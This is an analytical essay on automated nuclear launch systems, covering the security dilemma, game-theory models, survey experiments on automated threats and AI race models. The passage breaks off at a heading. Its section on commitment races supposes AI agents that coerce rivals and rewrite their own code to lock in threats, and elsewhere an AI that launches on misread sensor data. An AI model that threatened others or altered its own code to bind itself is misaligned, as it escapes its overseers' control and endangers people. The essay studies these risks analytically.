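A machine that waits for nuclear explosions on home soil before firing looks as defensive as a warning radar by Jervis's test, but rivals have only the owner's word that it waits. Most weapons have visible features that help rivals judge their purpose. Fixed guns cannot invade a neighbour, and short-range fighters cannot reach far into its territory. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed on little, but most accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. Launch software has no such visible features. The same computers, links and missiles can carry out an instruction to fire if the capital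 has been destroyed or an instruction to fire at six tomorrow morning. A program that could launch a whole force within minutes, with no officers to refuse or leak the plan, would also suit a surprise attack.

The owner could also change the launch rule overnight. Jervis argued that offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide, which gives peaceful states warning and lets them keep fewer arms in the meantime. A change to a launch rule could give no warning. A rival who read the code one day would not know what it contained the next, which is one reason an agreement on such systems would be hard to verify. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She reports that critics doubt the comparison partly because AI is digital and hard to detect.

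Observers can disagree about whether even plainly visible hardware is defensive or offensive. In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson wrote that a British railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian line to the same place would give Russia an offensive one.

Rivals could still judge some of the danger from the weapons connected to the software. If it controls a few inaccurate missiles and the rival keeps its deterrent in submarines, no launch rule, however aggressive, would let the owner disarm the rival. If it controls hundreds of accurate missiles and the rival relies on a few silos, the launch rule matters a great deal to the rival. So the problem of unreadable software is worst in the top left of the table, where the forces are already vulnerable.

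Even a system built only to retaliate could worry neighbours by making its owner bolder. Jervis cites Churchill's report of a remark by the German foreign minister in 1936. Once Germany had fortified its western border, the minister said, the countries of Central Europe would realise that the French could not get in, and would feel differently about their foreign policies. The forts were defensive, but Hitler could use them to protect one border while he threatened another. A leader who trusted a dead hand system to survive a strike on the country's leadership might likewise take more risks elsewhere.

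### Two states and a choice

A simple game shows how two states that both prefer human control could end up with two automated systems. States A and B each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep human control of launch or automate it. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps human control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
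| **A automates** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both states like mutual human control best. The worst outcome for either is to keep human control while the other automates. Let *p* be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will keep human control. On average A can then expect:

- 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* if it keeps human control;
- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it automates.

Keeping human control is better for A only if 4*p* is larger than 2 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that B will also keep it, so *p* must be larger than two-thirds. If A thinks that chance is 60 per cent, it expects 2.4 from keeping human control and 2.6 from automating, so it automates. B reasons the same way, so both automate and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping human control.

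Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters will eat well if they all stay to trap a stag, but one who doubts the others will leave to chase a rabbit. Jervis adds that voicing the doubt makes a hunter more likely to leave, because hearing that the others distrust him gives him more reason to expect them to leave first.

If the payoff for automating alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, automating is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is larger than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even if A were certain that B would keep human control, it would get 5 from automating and only 4 from restraint. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust, which solves the Stag Hunt, does not help here because each state wants to automate whatever it expects the other to do.

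Which game applies depends on whether a state would rather be the only one with an automated system than have neither side automate. A government that thinks a decapitation strike is unlikely should worry more about the machine starting a war by mistake, which makes the situation a Stag Hunt. A government may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it expects such a strike, hopes to use the machine to pressure its rival, or overrates the machine. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does, and a government that automated during one would probably underrate the risk of error.

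Glaser argues that a state that wants only security may come to value an advantage over a greedy rival, because the advantage would make it safer. Its preferences would then change from those of a Stag Hunt to those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. He notes that some game theorists object that a player's payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is. On either view, A's suspicion of B lowers A's estimate of *p* and makes automating alone look more attractive.

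Officials may also leave out the best outcome. In a 1903 memorandum, Nicholson compared the cases in which only Britain built its railway, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out the case in which neither built, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. Officials who made the same omission when analysing automated launch would compare payoffs of 3, 0 and 2, and would recommend automating even in the Stag Hunt, where both sides do best if neither automates.

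States face this choice repeatedly, and Jervis points out that cooperation becomes possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players expect to repeat indefinitely. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and retaliate if it cheats. This works for tariffs or warships, but it depends on detecting cheating. A state might not discover for years that its rival had automated its nuclear command, and one mistaken launch could end the repeated interaction that makes cooperation possible.

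### Secret systems and false claims

Governments respond to what they believe about a rival's system, so a secret system may provoke no response. Perimeter had been in service for about eight years when Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, and it is unclear how much American intelligence knew before then. Until American leaders learned of it, Perimeter could not provoke them into copying it, evading it or planning to attack it. The absence of an American dead hand in those years is therefore poor evidence that such systems do not alarm rivals. Its absence since 1993 is slightly better evidence, but the Cold War was over by then, and the United States had other ways to retaliate.

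Similarly, Jervis thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if the superpowers' leaders had understood how vulnerable their weapons were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Most European leaders made the opposite mistake before 1914. They believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, and they armed and mobilised accordingly, even though trenches and machine guns favoured the defence.

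Secrecy can therefore keep rivals calm, though it leaves them exposed to a mistaken launch by a machine they don't know about. It can also harm states that have not automated anything, because a rival may automate in response to a machine that does not exist. Suppose A has kept human control but, like every nuclear state, hides the workings of its command system. B knows that hidden launch software is possible and puts the chance that A has kept human control at one-half. In the Stag Hunt above, B then expects a payoff of 2 from keeping human control and 2.5 from automating, so it automates. Hatz cites a related conclusion by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied early attempts to control the atomic bomb and found that secrecy can undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

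A false announcement could have the same effect. A state that falsely claimed to have an automated launch system might hope for some deterrence without the risk of a malfunction. But rivals who believed the claim would build new weapons and change their alert postures, as they would in response to a real system. The state would also find it hard to withdraw the claim, since nobody can easily prove that a program does not exist.

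Exaggeration is more likely than invention, and it need not be deliberate. Korobushin's claim that Perimeter would fire without anyone pushing a button was probably an exaggeration. Officials today may call a system "AI-enabled" to impress a legislature or a foreign audience when the software only sorts sensor data. An intelligence analyst abroad has good reason to take such claims seriously, because the analyst would face worse consequences for missing a real dead hand than for reporting one that did not exist.

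### The objection from an assured second strike

Jervis's own account suggests that the security dilemma may matter less between well-armed nuclear states. A state with a second-strike capability can usually ignore changes in its rival's forces. If Russia automated its launch orders, for example, American submarines would be no easier to find. Both states can have this security at once, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Jervis also thought a second-strike capability was cheap, since in the 1970s the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

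In the game, a secure second strike raises the payoff of 0 that a state gets when it keeps human control and its rival automates. If that payoff rises to 1, A does best to keep human control when it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above one-half. At 1.5, a chance above one-third is enough. Above 2, A does best to keep human control whatever B does, as long as the payoff for automating alone stays at 3. American officials disagreed about this kind of payoff when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

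The objection is strong for the United States and Russia, but it depends on what leaders believe about their own forces. Jervis stresses that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and they may misjudge this. States with small arsenals have less room for error, and countries outside the rivalry can reduce it further. Seitz and Ji (2025) argue that non-nuclear states can now influence the nuclear balance with better missile defences and conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces. Arms that two countries build against each other may then threaten a third country's deterrent, and that country could lose confidence in its second strike even if its main rival had done nothing new.

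Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma, whatever the balance of offence and defence, and almost always compete for the means of security. If he is right, secure submarines will not stop rivals from reacting to an automated system. But they might react by building more submarines or better communications, so his theory gives more reason to expect competition in general than a second dead hand. Jervis himself conceded that states with secure forces might keep competing to show resolve, fearing that a failure to respond would look weak.

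The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack deters a rival's leaders from choosing to attack, but it does not protect against an AI that launches because it has misread sensor data. A state with missile submarines that could survive a first strike would therefore still have reason to want its rival's AI switched off.

A second-strike capability also does not remove the temptation to automate first. Suppose it raises the payoff for keeping human control against an automated rival from 0 to 2.5, while automating alone is worth 5 and mutual automation is still worth 2. Mutual automation is now the worst outcome for both states, and the game becomes Chicken. Each state would like to automate first and have the other keep human control, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will not back down.

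## Automated launch as a threat

In a game of Chicken, each state wants the other to believe that it will not back down. Nuclear states find this difficult because a leader who launches against a rival with a secure second-strike capability can expect to lose his own country. If he threatens to launch unless the rival gives way, the rival can reasonably doubt him. An automated launch system might remove that doubt if the leader could not switch it off, because it would carry out the threat regardless of the expected retaliation or his fear of it. He would be using the system as a commitment device, which makes a threat or promise believable by removing one's freedom to back down later.

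Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter a defensive system and warn that a state could also automate nuclear launch to help it conquer territory. The state could invade a neighbour and then set a machine to fire if anyone came to the neighbour's aid.

### Making a suicidal threat believable

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably to carrying it out, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Automated launch is an example of the first. In the usual illustration, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver lets the other see him throw his steering wheel out of the window, he can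 no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Schelling (1980) also described a less drastic method, "the threat that leaves something to chance". For example, if one of two climbers roped together threatens to jump unless the other does as he asks, the other may not believe him, because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, both really might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

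Even a small risk of a nuclear strike can give a target reason to yield to a demand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target loses 10 if it yields, 1,000 if it defies the demand and is struck, and nothing if it defies the demand and no strike follows. If *p* is the chance that defiance leads to a strike, the target expects to lose 1,000*p* by defying, so it does better to yield once *p* is above 1 per cent.

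The state making the threat also does better with a small risk than a large one. Suppose it gains 10 if the target yields and loses 1,000 to retaliation if it launches. If a machine is certain to fire on defiance, the threat is worth making only if the state is more than 99 per cent sure that the target will yield. If the machine has a 2 per cent chance of firing, and that is still enough to make the target yield, the state needs to be only two-thirds sure. History News Network carries a similar argument, in which one person's threat to drag another off a cliff with them is not credible, but a threat to take a 60 per cent chance of both falling might be.

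An automated launch system would probably be closer to the discarded steering wheel, since its designers would want it to fire every time the conditions were met. The target might still see the threat as a gamble, because it would not know whether the system was on or whether its sensors would work.

The machine might also fire by mistake after the target had yielded, which weakens the threat. Suppose the target puts the chance of a strike at 3 per cent if it defies and 2.5 per cent if it yields. Its expected loss is then 30 from defying and 35 from yielding, so it should defy. It has reason to yield only if yielding reduces the risk of a strike enough to outweigh what it gives up. The owner would therefore have to promise to switch the machine off once the target yielded, and the target would have to believe that promise as well as the threat.

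### The doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If someone attacked the United States, the computer would detonate the bombs automatically, and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn invented the device to dramatise the flaw in the orthodox view of the time that any nuclear war would be all-out and unstoppable.

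Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to a paper from the Hudson Institute, which he helped to found. The doomsday machine does very well on the first three, but Kahn rejected it because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill everyone, and no human could limit the damage. A real automated launch system could be set to fire a single missile, so it need not be this destructive. But it becomes less effective as a commitment the more it allows people to intervene.

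In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), Soviet leaders have switched on a doomsday machine but have not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends bombers to attack. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that a secret machine is useless as a deterrent. A state that wants to threaten its rivals with automated launch therefore has to tell them enough about it to be believed. Disclosure makes the arms-race problem worse than it was with Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret.

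### Three experiments in Britain

No state is known to have coerced another with an automated launch system, so the most direct evidence comes from surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

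In the first experiment, some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision to launch. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI would fire automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said how much they would support crossing it.

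Many scholars would expect Putin's threat to fail. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who combined statistics with case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the incursion, but India fought back.

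Study 1 recruited 800 British citizens in September 2023. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made people more reluctant to defy Putin. When the launch was automated, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying him, compared with 10.9 per cent when he kept the decision. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying him.

In Study 2, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to about 1,060 people. They removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override and the blunt wording could have exaggerated the effect. Participants still thought nuclear use was more likely when the launch was automated. They were also somewhat less willing to defy the threat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

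Study 3 in October 2024 used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs). Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automation, compared with a threat under Putin's control | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5 to 39.1 per cent) |
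| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3 to 28.2 per cent) |

Automation made the threat both more believable and more effective only in Study 1, which used the strongest wording. The MPs' responses are the hardest to explain, because automation made them less willing to defy Putin but did not make them think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, because nobody can bargain with a computer, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

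Both explanations are plausible, but the effect on the MPs was small. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people, and the average answer moved by 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Both changes were statistically significant, though a larger sample of politicians would give more precise estimates.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of a mistaken launch might encourage the target to back down. But in Study 1's answers about accidents, automation raised the perceived risk of a strike by about as much when NATO stayed out as when it crossed the line. Taken literally, these answers give NATO no extra reason to yield, by the arithmetic of the earlier example, because yielding would not avoid the added risk. Respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off after winning, or the machine may simply have frightened them.

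### Whether automated threats provoke rearmament

In Schwartz and Horowitz's Study 1, an automated Russian nuclear threat did not significantly increase how threatening people found Russia, their support for military spending, or their opposition to nuclear disarmament, compared with the same threat under Putin's control. Before running the surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that an automated threat would make people in the target state want more weapons, as would be expected if automated launch systems set off arms races.

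This does not rule out such an effect. In the scenario, Russia has already invaded an ally and threatened Britain with a nuclear strike, so most respondents were alarmed whichever version they read, and automation could add little to their alarm. A rival that automated its launch orders in peacetime might get a stronger reaction. The survey had no space to ask these questions of the MPs, who have more influence on military budgets.

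The results look different when explicit nuclear threats are compared with a vaguer threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that everyone in Study 1 first read a scenario in which Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. After this warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit nuclear threat, 56 per cent thought so, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also made respondents more afraid of Russia, more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons.

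Whether automation harms a state politically therefore depends on what the state would have done instead. Leaders usually prefer vague nuclear threats because these leave them free to do nothing. A leader who went from a vague threat to an automated one could expect the target's public to support rearmament. But most of that reaction seems to come from making the nuclear threat explicit, so automating a threat that was already explicit might provoke little more. Any benefit to the leader would also come within days, while the target state would take years to get new weapons.

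The surveys are weaker evidence of what a rival government would build. Respondents answered questions about military spending in general, which could pay for tanks or submarines as easily as for a copy of the Russian system. British citizens are also unlikely to think about nuclear command as planners in Washington or Beijing do. Public opinion can make it easier or harder for leaders to stand firm, but it does not determine whether they build a matching system or respond in another way.

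### Claiming that the machine is on

A leader could also bluff by saying the machine was on while leaving it off. Schwartz and Horowitz ruled this out by telling respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was running. Their results therefore describe a target that is sure of the facts, which a real government rarely would be. It would need to know that the software was running, that it could send a valid order to armed missiles, and that nobody had kept a way to stop it.

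Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could try to prove that launch is automated by testing the system where others can see it, making a public announcement that would be embarrassing to retract, or sending the target a private message. A test could show that the machine can launch a missile on its own, but not that the leader has no hidden off switch, which any sane leader would want. In a game of chicken, a driver can throw the steering wheel onto the road for the other driver to see, but a leader has no comparable way to show that the code for stopping a launch has been deleted.

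The target would also be more likely to believe a claim to have automated launch if it thought the state was technically advanced and its leader took risks and cared a great deal about what was at stake in the crisis. If the stakes are low, the target may doubt that anyone would take such a risk.

The threat can work even if the target doubts that the machine is on. In the earlier example, a target that is certain the machine would fire if switched on should yield once it thinks the chance that the machine is on exceeds 1 per cent. A leader might even prefer to leave the target unsure, since this would be less provocative than an announcement and easier to abandon.

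However, the example makes nuclear blackmail look far too easy. Almost any nuclear state could persuade others that there was a 1 per cent chance it would carry out its threat, yet governments often defy nuclear threats. The invented figure of 10 for the harm of yielding is probably too low. A state that gives in to one threat can expect more of them, and in the Estonian scenario it would also be abandoning an ally. If the harm of yielding is 300 and that of a strike is 1,000, the target should defy the threat unless it thinks a strike is at least 30 per cent likely, so a vague hint that a machine might be on would achieve little.

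The bluff would also be hard to repeat. If the target defied the threat and nothing happened, it would know that the machine had been off or had failed, or that someone had stopped it. The next threat would be less believable, and the leader might decide he had to switch the machine on.

### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins, so both drivers want to be first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, generalised this into a warning about advanced AI. He considered agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats, so each does best by committing itself irrevocably before the other does.

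Agents make worse commitments when they rush. Both would benefit from taking time to learn about each other, but each fears that the other will use that time to commit first. By "first", Kokotajlo means that the rival knows about the commitment when it makes its own choice, whatever the order in time. A commitment can't influence a rival that doesn't know about it, which is also why the secret machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails. If both agents commit before learning what the other has done, they can end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

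The game of Chicken at the end of the last section shows how this could happen with automated launch. A state got 5 for automating alone, 4 if both kept human control, 2.5 for keeping human control against an automated rival, and 2 if both automated. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B will automate. A then expects 3.5 from automating and 3.25 from keeping human control, so it automates. B reasons the same way, and both get 2. A would keep human control only if it thought B was at least two-thirds likely to automate. Trust therefore has the opposite effect from the one it had in the Stag Hunt, because the surer A is that B will keep human control, the more A expects to gain by automating.

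When both sides have bound themselves, the outcome depends on what they have committed to. Suppose A and B both have troops in a disputed province. If each machine will fire unless the other side's troops are gone by Friday, both armies can withdraw and nobody launches. But if A's machine will fire unless A holds the whole province, and B's will fire unless B does, no outcome satisfies both. Two machines that only retaliate do not conflict in this way, provided neither falsely detects an attack.

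*The Commitment Races problem* gives a similar example with two AI systems that have each resolved to punish bullying. They disagree slightly about which demands are fair, so each sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war. States could make the same mistake over a red line. One might see its ultimatum as a defence of the status quo while its rival saw it as blackmail, and each might set its machine to resist the other.

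One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, and that concern for reputation usually deters bullying. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment by changing its own code, and that such commitments would be easier to believe than human ones. A government could also write its threat into launch software, but the claim about believability is weaker for governments because their rivals cannot inspect the program. Governments also deal with each other for decades and remember who bullied them, so they have more reason for restraint than the agents in Kokotajlo's argument.

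Kokotajlo presented his claims as "weakly held", and later writers have not settled them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, first argued that a superintelligent AI could protect itself by committing before it modelled the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, though it might still offer a way to stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. For nuclear states, the commitment race is conjecture. No two governments are known to have raced to automate their launch orders, and leaders who dislike giving up control may be slower to bind themselves than the theory assumes.

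### Medvedev, Trump and the Dead Hand

The closest recent case is an exchange of social-media posts in 2025, after President Donald Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine. On 28 July, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, warned him that the ultimatum was a step towards war. Trump called Medvedev a failed former president and told him to watch his words. Medvedev replied that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be" (DW, 2025). On 1 August, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions".

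The Moscow Times' *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (2025) dates the Dead Hand post to Thursday, while Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) dates it to Friday morning. Axios also wrote that the submarines would go close to Russian waters, but Trump did not say where in his post. He also did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

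The announcement may have changed little at sea. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thinks Trump probably meant ballistic missile submarines and that the order probably made some of them readier to fire, but concedes that the details are unclear. He considers the message a calculated warning and thinks Russia had no reason to respond, since some American submarines and all the silo missiles were already on alert. Shelton (2025), in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, similarly said on 4 August that American submarines were always on alert, and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

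This may not be a case of a state changing its nuclear posture in response to an automated threat. Trump blamed Medvedev's "highly provocative statements" without saying which ones, and the two men had been trading insults for days. Trump might have done the same if Medvedev had mentioned ordinary missiles. Medvedev also has limited influence in Moscow, and Perimeter was an old system that the United States had known about for decades. It may since have become more capable. Yesina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System*, reports that British and Danish journalists inferred a large upgrade from Russian procurement records. But Medvedev did not claim in 2025 that anyone had switched it on, or say what would make it fire.

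## Crash programmes: building a matching system

Trump answered Medvedev by announcing that he had ordered two submarines to move. A government that took a rival's automated launch system more seriously might build its own. If it was frightened enough, it might do so as a crash programme, a hurried effort that relaxes the usual testing requirements and cost limits.

Building a matching system has no obvious benefit. Unlike a fighter aircraft, which can shoot down another fighter, a launch system can do nothing to a rival's. If a Russian system fired by mistake, an American one could not stop the missiles. It could only make sure the United States fired back, which American submarines can already do.

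### Why copy a machine that copying does not stop

The most natural reason to build a matching system is speed. A government that needs ten minutes to find its advisers may feel that it has already lost to one that can order a launch in seconds. But the AI shortens only the time its owner takes to decide. A Russian ICBM would fly no faster because a computer had ordered the launch, so the American president would have the same few minutes as before. The president might lose earlier warning, from signs that Russian leaders were meeting or that crews were going on alert. A state with poor radars and few missiles may depend on such signs, so it would have some reason to want a faster system, but the United States would have little.

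Prestige is a weaker reason to build a matching system. Hatz describes research that stresses the role of prestige in the space race, and suggests a parallel with American and Chinese rivalry over AI. But the Moon landing was televised, whereas a state would gain no prestige from a launch machine it kept secret, and announcing one would show that the government doubted its own officers.

Planners who do not know what a rival's software can do may also fear that it gives the rival an advantage, and they may build something similar to find out. That is a good reason to start a research programme, but not to connect the resulting system to missiles. However, an agency that has paid for a working system will probably look for a use for it.

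Domestic pressure may be the strongest reason a state builds a matching system. An opposition politician can ask why the enemy has such a system and their own country does not. The correct answer is that submarines make one unnecessary, but that takes longer to explain, and much of the evidence is secret. The arms manufacturers and military services that would build or run the system have reason to keep raising the question.

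### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of how one side's arming feeds the other's comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as two equations, where *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms and *t* is time:

- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
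- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's arms grow. The term *ky* is that country's reaction to the other's arms, so a nervous country has a high *k*. The term *ax* is the slowdown caused by the expense and fatigue of keeping up its existing arms. The constant *g* is grievance, which according to Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* is positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one. The second equation describes the second country in the same way.

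Suppose that both countries have a drag of 1 and a grievance of 1, and react to each other with equal strength *k*. Arms stop growing when *kx* − *x* + 1 = 0, which gives a level of 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.5, both settle at 2. If it is 0.9, they settle at 10. Once *k* exceeds 1, each country's reaction outweighs the drag and arms keep growing. In general, the race is stable if *ab* is larger than *kl*. Near the limit, a small increase in nervousness greatly raises the level at which arms settle, and the countries might not notice how close they are to the limit.

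Two contented countries can also end up in an arms race. Let *g* be −1 on both sides, so neither has a grievance, and *k* be 1.5. If both start with arms of 1, the arms shrink. If both start with 3, the arms grow without limit, because each country reacts to the other's existing stock. Richardson suspected that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" was really defensiveness, with a high *k* mistaken for a high *g*.

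Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The annual increases were £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million, and when he plotted them against the total budget they lay almost on a straight line, as the equations predict, though there were only four points. Later tests have given the model less support. Smith finds limited evidence in data over time for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

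The model also leaves no room for decisions, as *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) points out. Richardson accepted this, saying that the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

The equations don't apply directly to launch machines, because a state needs only one, but *x* could stand for spending on automated command or for the minutes a state has removed from its launch procedure. On the second reading, a runaway race would end when neither side had any time left to remove, whereas a runaway race in missiles could end in bankruptcy.

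### What hurry does to testing

Richardson's equations include the number of arms but not how well they work. This is a serious omission for launch software, since a crash programme would probably save time by cutting tests. Nobody has sensor data from a large nuclear attack, so the most useful trial might be to run the software on live data for years, unconnected to any missile, and count how often it reported an attack. If it made false reports at random, about once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none would be 82 per cent in a one-year trial and about 14 per cent in a ten-year trial.

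*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition leads developers to accept such risks. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

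Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

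If every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader discourages this by lowering its own safety to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. At that point the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it. A leader with a small lead over a bitter enemy therefore has to give up almost all precautions. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the most risk.

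The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows nothing doesn't know of a close rival to react to. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, as does a higher *µ*, which means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually raise the risk. In the top-left cell, having five teams instead of two would raise it from zero to 60 per cent. The bottom row shows that full information can be safer than partial information when enmity and *µ* are both low.

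The result about information depends on a rather extreme assumption, that even the smallest lead guarantees winning the race. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park, 2024) relaxes it. Learning about a rival then has two effects: states that find they are close cut their safety work, and states that find they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads are decisive, the second effect is larger, and open information is safer than each state knowing only about itself. This version seems closer to automated launch. A state gains little from having a machine that only retaliates a month before its rival does, so openness about the machine should calm rivals more than it alarms them. The exception is a race to make a commitment before the other side does, where a small lead might decide the outcome.

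*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose in each round whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, which both states would consider worse than losing.

Stafford and his co-authors find that whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one depends on the state that is behind. If that state has little chance of winning, or could live with the other side's victory, it waits, and the danger rises only when it catches up. If it dreads losing and could still win by cutting corners, it gambles. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a system it understands better. The leader may also hurry, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster.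 On this reasoning, the most dangerous imitator would be a state with good missiles, second-rate software and a great fear of its rival.

They also find that safety research can backfire. If a launch machine had a 10 per cent chance of firing by mistake in a crisis, probably nobody would switch it on. If engineers cut that chance to 1 per cent, some leader might switch it on, and the risk of a mistaken launch would rise from zero. When states are so hostile that they would use the more dangerous version anyway, making it safer reduces the risk.

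The results of these models depend on their assumptions, and both assume a reward for finishing first. The way the United States behaved when it thought a rival was pulling ahead is a better guide to what frightened governments do.

### The missile gap

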